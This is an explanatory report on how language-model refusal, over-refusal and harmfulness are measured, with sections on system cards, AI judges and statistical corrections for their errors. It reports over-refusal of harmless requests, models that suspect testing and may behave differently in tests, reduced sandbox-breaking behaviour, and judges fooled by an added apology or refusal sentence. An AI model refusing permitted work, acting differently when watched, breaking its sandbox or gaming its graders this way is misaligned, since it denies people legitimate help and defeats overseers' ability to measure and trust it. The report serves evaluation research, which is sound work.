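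Mistakes in the "harmless" labels matter more as refusal rates fall. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a set of prompts that only sound harmful. The set's developers screened it with the WildGuard classifier, which rejected 33 of 2,590 prompts that used figurative language (1.3%). If a benchmark still contained a similar share of harmful prompts, a model that correctly refused them would appear to over-refuse about 1.3% of the time.

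### More discerning or only more cautious

Suppose a developer trains model A in two different ways, producing models B and C. Testers send each model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests that sound harmful. Each model's combined score averages the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Combined score | d′ |
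|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 74% | 2.1 |
| B | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2.0 |
| C | 70% | 2% | 84% | 2.6 |

B and C both gain ten points on the combined score. On a graph with refusals of harmless requests on the x-axis and refusals of harmful requests on the y-axis, C is directly above A because it refuses more harmful requests but the same share of harmless ones. B refuses more of both, so it is above and to the right of A, closer to the corner where a model refuses everything.

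The last column, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. The theory treats a model as if it judged how dangerous each request looks and refused whenever the danger passed a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both refusal rates. To raise one without the other, the model has to get better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and d′ measures how well it does so:

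d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2. The formula assumes that apparent danger follows a bell curve of the same width for both harmful and harmless requests, which is at best roughly true of a language model. Even so, it shows that B is no better than A at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and only refuses more readily, while C distinguishes them better.

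B stops more harmful requests than C, so it might still be the right choice where a missed attack would do severe damage. But most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, and the harmless ones were all as tricky as those in the test, then out of 100,000 requests B would stop 14 more harmful ones than C and refuse about 14,000 more harmless ones. Combining the two rates into one score with equal weights settles this tradeoff without showing it to the reader.

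Researchers disagree about how closely refusing harmful prompts is linked to refusing harmless ones. *OR-Bench* found a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 between the two rates, which suggests that most models in 2024 achieved safety by being more cautious in general. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on the same benchmark, with a Llama model as the judge, and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. It concludes that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting its vulnerability.

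That claim is too strong for 21 models, because the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. The spread in results is better evidence. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, while several models almost never complied with harmful requests. One over-refusing model, Llama-3-8B, declined to create a website with "debatable content". A low rate of harmful compliance evidently no longer requires a high rate of over-refusal, at least on this benchmark's prompts.

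### Responses that are neither compliance nor refusal

Both rates require classifying each response as either compliance or refusal, but many responses partly comply and partly refuse. Suppose a user asks how burglars get past a common front-door lock. One model describes the lock's weak point but leaves out the technique for exploiting it. Another declines to describe the technique and recommends a lock that resists it. A third responds "I can't help with burglary" and then gives every step.

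A judge that checks for refusals would probably classify the second and third responses the same way. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives one judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a definition of refusal based on phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". Both responses fit that definition, although the second would be useful to a homeowner and the third to a burglar.

The paper also has a finer scale, from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a response that shuts down the conversation or scolds the user. Level 2 covers hedging, limited compliance, and refusing the exact request while offering a useful safe alternative. The scale would show a model moving from blunt refusals to softer ones, which a yes-or-no judge would miss. But a 2 may be ideal for a harmful request and annoying for a harmless one, so the score has to be read together with the kind of prompt.

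*Safety for Whom?* measures refusal and harm separately on the same responses. WildGuard labels refusals and Llama Guard labels unsafe content in responses to 602 prompts from HarmBench, 313 from StrongREJECT and 2,000 from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. The two labels let researchers identify refusals that still contain harmful content and safe responses that don't refuse.

A model's average refusal rate and average rate of unsafe responses don't determine how many of its safe responses are refusals. If a model refuses 80% of prompts and 15% of its responses are unsafe, safe responses that don't refuse could make up anywhere from 5% to 20% of the total, depending on how many of the unsafe responses begin with a refusal. Publishing the counts for all four combinations of refusal and safety would settle this.

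*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* uses GPT-5.1 to judge whether a refusal was unwarranted. To do this correctly, the judge must both recognise a refusal and classify the request as harmless. If the judge is as cautious about a topic as the model it is evaluating, it may classify an unwarranted refusal as justified.

### Safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI changed its training to deal with these in-between cases. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model to choose between complying and refusing relies too much on guessing the user's intent. One example is a question about how much electric current it takes to ignite a firework. A professional setting up a display and someone building a bomb could ask it in the same words. OpenAI's older model o3 answered in full. GPT-5 declined to give the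 specifics, explained why, and pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's instructions.

Safe-completion training scores the response instead of the decision to refuse. One score, s, measures whether the response keeps within OpenAI's safety policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is, including by offering safe alternatives. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s

Suppose full instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, and a safe partial answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The policy learns to give as much help as it safely can. Averaging the two scores would work badly because the dangerous instructions would get 0.5, almost as much as the flat refusal's 0.55.

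Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5 with o3. They report that safe-completion training made models much more helpful and also safer, particularly on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence for the method, since GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

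*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* targets over-refusal more directly. On harmless prompts, its reward averages a helpfulness score from the Skywork reward model and a score from GPT-5-mini for not refusing. Here AI feedback discourages refusal, so whether AI feedback makes a model more or less cautious depends on what the feedback model is told to reward.

### What current system cards report

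Developers publish their own safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which OpenAI's policies do not prohibit the model's response and actions. A model that refused every request would score 100%, so OpenAI also plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in both. The company says that Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests and less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats, which a count of refusals would miss.

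OpenAI says its standard safety tests use an autograder, a tool that scores outputs automatically, to check for unsafe output. If the grader is one of the developer's own models, it might favour the developer's newer ones.

Anthropic reports a harmless response rate on requests that violate its usage policy and a refusal rate on benign requests about sensitive topics. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model rarely over-refuses and has a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The earlier card for Opus 5 described that model's over-refusal as among the lowest of any recent model.

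Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) gives precise rates for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives precise rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
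| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99.71% | 0.82% |

The rows don't rank the models, because Anthropic changed the tests between cards. For Mythos Preview, it added a category for illegal and controlled substances, which accounts for almost all of the model's lower harmless rate. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time in that category, while Opus 4.6 failed less than 5%. The category can have carried at most about 9% of the weight, since the overall rate was still 97.84%. A model can therefore score near 98% overall and still fail about a quarter of the time on one subject.

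The system prompt also affects the rates. Haiku 5.5 scored 99.71% with a near-final version of the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the website's safety instructions than with no system prompt. A business that builds on a model without a system prompt may see more harmful responses than the published rate suggests.

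Comparing safety scores across developers is even harder. Ulurmak and Kurban found that developers do not consistently apply any one protocol covering several aspects of safety, and they advise against combining the evidence into a single safety score. OpenAI warns that even its own scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

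### Scores close to 100%

Claude Opus 4 had a harmless response rate of 97.27% in 2025, and Anthropic reported 98.76% for its successor, Opus 4.1. These rates left later models little room to improve.

Even with 10,000 requests per model, chance could easily explain the difference between Haiku 5.5's 99.71% and Opus 4.5's 99.78%. But the fall in over-refusal from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5 to 0.82% for Haiku 5.5 would be statistically significant with 1,000 requests per model.

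Grading errors also matter more when scores are nearly perfect. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that the harmlessness scores of Anthropic's November 2026 models slipped somewhat, but suspects that the model is often right and the grading rubric wrong. This guess is reasonable to check, since a person can read every failed response when there are only three in 1,000.

The public benchmarks for over-refusal have the same problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six commercial models and counted unanimous refusals. The rates on XSTest were between 0.4% and 2.8%, which would be one to seven refusals on 250 safe prompts. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to trigger refusals, the rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%, so it still distinguishes between the models. The paper also describes tests of harmful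 requests as near the ceiling, but refusal rates there ranged from 59.7% to 98.4%, so the lowest were well below it.

OpenAI's standard tests had become relatively saturated, so it now reports results on Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and says that the error rates do not represent those in ordinary traffic.

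Prompts chosen this way can make the new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 5% of requests, but on different ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its jailbreak tests, where earlier models score lower partly because the attacks were designed to break them. A fairer test would include prompts that the new model handles badly, or a fresh sample chosen without reference to either model.

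Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 included experimental, harder versions of its tests for harmful and harmless requests. The company also uses long conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers the model toward harm. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in the conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

Tests of models that write code or operate a computer leave the most room for improvement, and they show how differently the two rates can move:

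- Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. It also helped with more of the permitted security tasks, so it became more discerning.
- Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. At least part of that gain came from caution.
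- Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested, and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. It was the most permissive of them.

Harder tests don't help if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. For example, a model might refuse more carefully in a test than with a customer.

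### Refusals that the model did not write

Filters complicate comparisons of refusal rates, as they do with attack success rates. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* distinguishes refusals that the model writes from blocks by a filter on the request or the finished response. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a filter blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Someone who saw only the 23.6% total would attribute all of it to the model's training, although the filter caused most of it.

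On harmful requests, the same filter can make the model look worse. Opus 5 wrote refusals to 71.1% of 97 harmful prompts, against 95.9% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. But the filter blocked another 18.6% before Opus 5 could respond, and Opus 5 refused about 87% of the prompts that got past it.

Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these false alarms. It says the filters on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign or borderline uses while it works to make them more accurate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published at launch, reports that the first version's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

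Both figures include requests that the filters were right to stop, so neither is an over-refusal rate. When Fable 5.2's filters block a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Opus model responds instead, so the user may still get an answer. The same exchange could therefore be scored as a refusal or as an answered request, depending on whether a benchmark counts the block or the older model's response.

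### Whether the cards isolate AI feedback

The harmlessness comparisons in these cards are between finished models, which differ in far more than their feedback. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from what went into its pretraining data to how its responses were graded during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's comparisons of Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 likewise reflect every difference between the two models. Neither company's comparisons isolate the effect of AI feedback, even if it played a large part in training.

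Anthropic has a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, but the card uses it to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Giving both versions the same harmful and harmless requests would show the effect of the safety training as a whole, but not how much of that effect came from AI feedback.

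## How accurate AI judges are, and how to correct for their errors

Most attack success rates and refusal rates now come from an AI judge, so a change in either rate can reflect the judge's mistakes as well as the model's behaviour. Researchers estimate how often a judge is wrong by having people label some of the same responses and comparing the two sets of labels.

### Checking a judge against human labels

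A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. Its precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. Human labels determine which responses count as harmful, and these labels can also be wrong.

In the comparison of eight evaluators by Wan and colleagues, the human labels marked 48 of the 1,040 responses as harmful. The published counts of missed harm and false alarms give these rates for five of the evaluators:

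| Evaluator | Agreement with the human labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes-or-no verdict with stated criteria | 98% | 81% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 94% | 98% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 56% | 99% | 82% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 97% | 85% | 97% | 60% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 92% | 27% | 95% | 22% |

Agreement with the human labels is a weak measure of accuracy here because few responses were harmful. An evaluator that called every response harmless would agree with the labels 95% of the time, more often than OpenAI's moderation tool did, while missing every harmful one. The HarmBench classifier and the search for refusal phrases agreed with the labels about equally often, but they made different errors. The classifier missed 21 of the 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones, while the search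 missed 7 and wrongly flagged 27.

The errors also depend on where researchers set the cutoff. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave an attack success rate of 4.6%. Counting only ratings of 5, as some published studies do, gave 1.3% from the same ratings.

### Why precision falls as a model becomes safer

Precision depends on how common harm is. If h is the share of responses that are truly harmful, then

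precision = (sensitivity × h) / (sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h))

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, and give it 1,000 responses:

| Truly harmful | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, but its precision falls because there is less harm to find and more harmless text to flag by mistake. Researchers therefore can't reuse a precision figure measured before safety training for the model after training, even if the judge behaves the same way.

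The false alarms also set a minimum for the measured rate. In the last row, the judge flags about 5.9% of responses as harmful when the true figure is 1%. If further training removed all the remaining harm, the judge would still flag 5%.

### The agreement that judges' makers report

Researchers who build a judge often check it themselves and report high agreement with people. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents from attacks, reports 94% agreement for one judge and 98% for another. For each judge, the researchers sampled equal numbers of attacks it had labeled successful and unsuccessful, then inspected what the agent had done. In every disagreement, the judge had wrongly labeled an attack successful. Since attacks labeled successful made up half of each sample, the judges' precision must have been about 88% and 96%.

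This check is better than many because it includes attacks that the judge had marked as failed. People overturned none of those verdicts, though the paper warns that the judge may still make errors outside the sample.

An AI judge can agree with people on most examples and still miss many successful jailbreaks. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a combination of three automated evaluators agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 labelled examples but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. It missed 33% of them in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so it would make a model that fails on biology look safer than one that fails equally often on cybersecurity.

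*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of responses, the rate it reports can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 90% agreement on each of two models, the judge could overstate one rate by 10 points and understate the other by 10, so agreement alone guarantees the right ranking only when the true gap exceeds 20 points. Errors usually cancel out to some extent, but the remaining error can still distort a ranking. In one of the paper's experiments, Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the questions on the MMLU knowledge test correctly, graded ten leading models on that test, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

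### Judges on responses that already look harmful

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse accuracy than the makers' own checks. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, plainly and with four kinds of jailbreak. A StrongREJECT judge scored how useful each response was to an attacker. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that scored above 0.5. They used a scale from 1 (a refusal with an explanation) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked.

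By that standard, 1,437 of the responses, or about 22%, were harmful, so nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT judge's flags in this collection were false alarms. The paper's text swaps the percentages, giving 78% for the harmful responses and 22% for the 5,205 harmless ones.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled responses, chosen so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack, and guessing would score 50%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the responses. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

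A different cutoff would not have made the judges accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers calculated how often JailJudge would score a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one. The rate was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

To see how this affects published results, the researchers multiplied attack success rates by the judge's precision. In their main example, Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction, because false alarms accumulate over so many attempts.

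The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that the attack produced at least one harmful response is 22% with one flag and 92% with ten. False alarms on the same request probably have similar causes, so the real chance with ten flags would be lower.

The judges also tended to fail on the same responses. For each of the four judges, the researchers looked at the responses that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, the fourth judge should have been about as accurate on these responses as on the rest. Instead, judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of them.

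A shared tendency to flag too much could explain part of this drop. Suppose four judges each flag 80% of harmful responses and 70% of harmless ones, and otherwise err independently. On a set with equal numbers of each, every judge is right 55% of the time. When three of them misjudge a response, it is nearly always harmless, and the fourth is right only about 31% of the time. Mistakes in the human labels would also look like shared errors, although the researchers reviewed 90 of the labels and agreed with 95% of them. Whatever the causes, a majority vote among such judges would not remove the errors, because on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

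The study's main limitation is that people labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged. This excludes plain refusals, which make up most of a model's output under attack and which judges generally classify correctly. A judge that classifies 9,000 plain refusals correctly and is right on 55% of another 1,000 responses that look harmful has an overall accuracy of 95.5%. The same judge could therefore show near-chance accuracy in this study and high agreement in its maker's own check.

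The labels also can't reveal harm that the StrongREJECT judge missed. The corrected attack success rates exclude false alarms but don't include successful attacks that the judge missed, so they may be too low.

The judge's accuracy on difficult responses matters for measuring an improvement. If two models each refuse 90% of requests outright, the judge's verdicts on the other 10% determine which one looks safer.

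### The same responses, from 3% to 53%

HarmBench's developers released 596 responses with labels from three people each, which they had used to validate their classifier. These include responses that no judge had flagged, so they can reveal missed harm. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran that classifier and three small general-purpose models on the set. The majority of human labels put about 270 of the responses, or 45%, in the harmful group. The precision and sensitivity that Gao reports imply the following attack success rates:

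| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The general-purpose judges did badly partly because they were small, and Gao did not tune the instructions. In Wan and colleagues' data, GPT-4o caught 67% to 85% of the harmful responses, depending on which of four sets of instructions it followed.

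The HarmBench classifier's sensitivity was 97% on the set Gao used but 56% on the data from Wan and colleagues. Gao's set was built to validate this classifier, and its human labels follow the classifier's definition of harm. The annotator in the other study judged harm differently, notably on misinformation. A judge's error rate therefore depends on the responses and on what the people labelling them count as harmful, so researchers can't look up a single rate and apply it to a new model.

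Like *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Gao suggests multiplying a measured attack success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this works well, turning 53% into 44%. For Qwen2.5-7B it turns 8.4% into 7.9%, slightly further from the true 45%, because that judge's main fault is missing harm. Gao acknowledges that the shortcut can't fix missed harm. Dividing by sensitivity as well would fix it:

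true rate = measured rate × precision / sensitivity

Swapping the judge can also change the results of security scans. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines Garak, a popular open-source program that runs many attacks on a model and reports how many succeed. Most of Garak's own evaluators look for fixed words or patterns. The researchers compared them with a general-purpose judge, Grok 4.1, on about 23,000 responses from three models. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The paper reports that attack success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator.

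Erez and colleagues also report that their approach raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. They measured accuracy mainly against the verdicts of another AI model, GPT-5.2, although a check with human labels supported those verdicts. If Grok and GPT-5.2 made some of the same mistakes, the true accuracy is below 89%. The finding about the 22 categories is better supported, because when two evaluators disagree on a response, at least one must be wrong.

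### How an apology changes the verdict

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. Most refusals contain an apology, so a judge that looked only for apologies would label many ordinary responses correctly. But it would mislabel a response that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether an apology would sway 11 AI judges. They showed each judge two copies of the same response, one with an added opening that apologised and said the chatbot could not respond. The copies were equally safe, so the right verdict was a tie. Most judges preferred the copy with the apology. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that copy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points.

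In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to every response from one of them. That model's win rate shifted by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. It shifted by 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo and by 8 points in the opposite direction for Command R. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably less affected. Combining several judges made the verdicts steadier but did not remove the effect.

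All 11 judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may react differently. But Gao found a similar weakness in 2026 by altering harmful responses that each judge had correctly flagged. Adding one sentence of refusal at the start changed the verdict to harmless in 39% to 88% of cases for the three general-purpose judges, and in 0.4% of cases for the HarmBench classifier. The added sentence also misled human annotators twice in an audit of 80 altered responses.

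Safety training is likely to change wording in this way. Suppose AI feedback teaches a model to begin risky answers with an apology and a warning but leaves the instructions that follow unchanged. The measured rate of harm would fall because the judge's sensitivity had fallen.

### Correcting a measured rate

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can work back from the measured rate to the true one. The judge flags some truly harmful responses and, by mistake, some harmless ones:

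measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, using human labels to estimate their sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

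The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by 1/J. A judge that is right 55% of the time on a balanced set has a J of 0.1, which is too low for any correction to make it useful, because an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 40% of responses harmful before AI-feedback training and 10% after it.

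- Before training, the true rate is (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 41%.
- After training, if the judge's errors stay the same, the true rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 6%. The true fall is 35 points, so the judge has understated the gain by 5 points.
- If training has changed the model's style so that the judge's sensitivity drops to 0.3, the true rate after training is (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.25, or 20%. The true fall is then 21 points, and the judge has overstated the gain by 9.

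If the judge's error rates stay constant, the measured change is J times the true change, so an imperfect judge understates the gain. The judge's mistakes are a reason to think the gain is smaller than reported only if the error rates changed during training. In this example, a drop in sensitivity to about 0.17 would produce the whole measured fall with no real improvement.

The judge's specificity can change too. If the trained model explains its refusals by describing the danger, the judge may mistakenly flag more of those refusals as harmful. If specificity were 0.90 after training, false alarms alone would account for the measured 10%, and the true rate would be zero.

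### Why each model needs its own labels

In the data from Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed harmful responses from Llama 3 more often than from Llama 2. It caught 17 of Llama 2's 22 harmful responses (77%) but only 10 of Llama 3's 26 (38%). This largely explains why it rated Llama 3 safer, although the human labels showed almost no difference between the two models.

Correcting both attack success rates with the classifier's average error rates widens the false gap between the models from 2.5 percentage points to 4.5, because Llama 2's rate rises from 4.4% to 6.9% and Llama 3's from 1.9% to 2.4%.

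*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, so the entire interval favored the wrong model. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

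Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident mistake, but J was so close to zero that the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler recommends that researchers report J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference suggests that using one set of error rates for both models is unsafe, but a small difference doesn't prove that it's safe, since a shared correction also produced a false gap between the same two models in mathematics, where their true accuracy was almost equal.

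A test of AI-feedback training therefore needs human labels on responses from both the untrained and the trained model, including responses the judge did not flag, because any harm it missed is among those. In the worked example, fewer than 1% of the trained model's unflagged responses are harmful if the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.9 after training, and about 16% are if it drops to 0.3. People who read 200 of these responses would find one or two harmful ones in the first case and about 31 in the second, so labeling a modest number of responses could distinguish a gain of 35 points from one of 21.

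### Combining a few human labels with many AI judgements

Researchers can also estimate the true rate without calculating sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's verdicts on a large sample and adjusts them by the judge's average error on a small sample that people have labelled:

estimate = share flagged in the large sample + (share that people call harmful in the small sample − share flagged in the small sample)

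Suppose the judge flags 10% of 5,000 responses from the trained model as harmful. People label another 200 of its responses, chosen at random, and call 40 of them harmful, while the judge flags only 20. The judge understated the rate by 10 points in the small sample, so the corrected estimate is 10% + 10%, or 20%. For the untrained model, the judge flags 40% of 5,000 responses. In a separate random sample of 200, people call 82 harmful and the judge flags 80, so the corrected estimate is 41%. The estimated harmful rate therefore falls by 21 points, compared with 30 points using the judge's verdicts alone.

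This method works whatever causes the judge's errors, as long as the labelled responses are a random sample from the same model and the human labels are sound. The small samples add uncertainty. With the errors in the worked example, the 95% interval for the fall is about 14 to 28 points, which is wide but enough to show that the judge's figure of 30 points overstates the gain.

A poor judge can make the plain version of the method less precise than using the human labels alone. For the trained model above, adding the judge's verdicts raises the standard error from 2.8 points to about 2.9. A refined version avoids this problem by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, the refined version was the only method to put the right model ahead, although with Mistral Large as the judge it estimated a lead of 14.9 points instead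 of 4.8.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels determines how much the judge can help. If that correlation is ρ and judgements are free, each human label is worth as much as

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. In the worked example, 200 human labels on the untrained model are worth about 740. On the trained model they are worth only about 225, because the judge now misses most of the harm. Even if its sensitivity had stayed at 0.9, they would be worth only about 360, since verdicts correlate less well with the truth when harm is rare.

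Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when a strong model judged much weaker ones.

In a safety test, a model's harmless rate takes the place of its accuracy, so the limit applies when a judge agrees with people no more often than it would by calling every response harmless. For example, if 99% of a model's responses are harmless, the limit applies to a judge that agrees with people 98% of the time. It also applied to OpenAI's moderation tool in the data from Wan and colleagues, where 95% of responses were harmless and the tool agreed with people on 92%.

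Successful safety training makes this limit harder to avoid, because it raises the agreement a judge needs. Measuring a 1% rate of harmful responses to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 human labels without a judge. With a judge to which the limit applies, it still takes at least about 750, and comparing two such models takes that many for each.

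## Why a judge may share the errors of the AI feedback

A judge whose error rates stay the same during training understates a gain in harmlessness. It can overstate the gain only if its error rates change in the trained model's favour. Training on AI feedback gives a specific reason to expect that change when the judge is the feedback model or a related model.

Suppose a feedback model wrongly treats dangerous instructions as harmless whenever they come with a warning. Before training on its feedback, a policy gives dangerous instructions in 40 of 100 responses, none of them with a warning. After training, it gives them in 25 of 100, and 20 of those carry a warning. A judge that makes the same mistake about warnings counts 40 harmful responses before training and 5 after it, a fall of 35. A judge that doesn't make this mistake counts 25 after training and so measures the true fall of 15.

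The general argument has three premises:

1. AI feedback contains systematic errors, meaning mistakes that recur on a certain kind of response.
2. Training moves the policy towards responses that those errors reward.
3. The AI judge used for evaluation tends to make the same errors.

If all three are true, the measured gain exceeds the true one.

### Errors in the labels

Lee and colleagues compared their AI labeller's choices with people's on a sample of the harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's dataset. The labeller agreed with people on 69.2% to 72.1% of the pairs, depending on the wording of the instructions and the number of worked examples.

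Nearly three in ten AI labels differed from the human ones, but not all of these were necessarily wrong, since crowdworkers make mistakes too and some pairs have no clearly less harmful response. Lee and colleagues also trained one preference model on human labels and another on AI labels, then tested both on human choices that neither had seen. The model trained on human labels predicted 72.1% of the choices, and the one trained on AI labels predicted 69.7%. The first model had trained on more than 40,000 human choices and still failed on 28% of new ones, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency among people. The 2.4-point gap between the models is a better but still rough measure of the AI labels' errors. It may be too large, because the human training labels and the test labels came from the same source.

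An agreement rate also doesn't separate random mistakes from recurring ones. The preference model learns little from random mistakes because they largely average out over many thousands of labels, but recurring mistakes don't average out.

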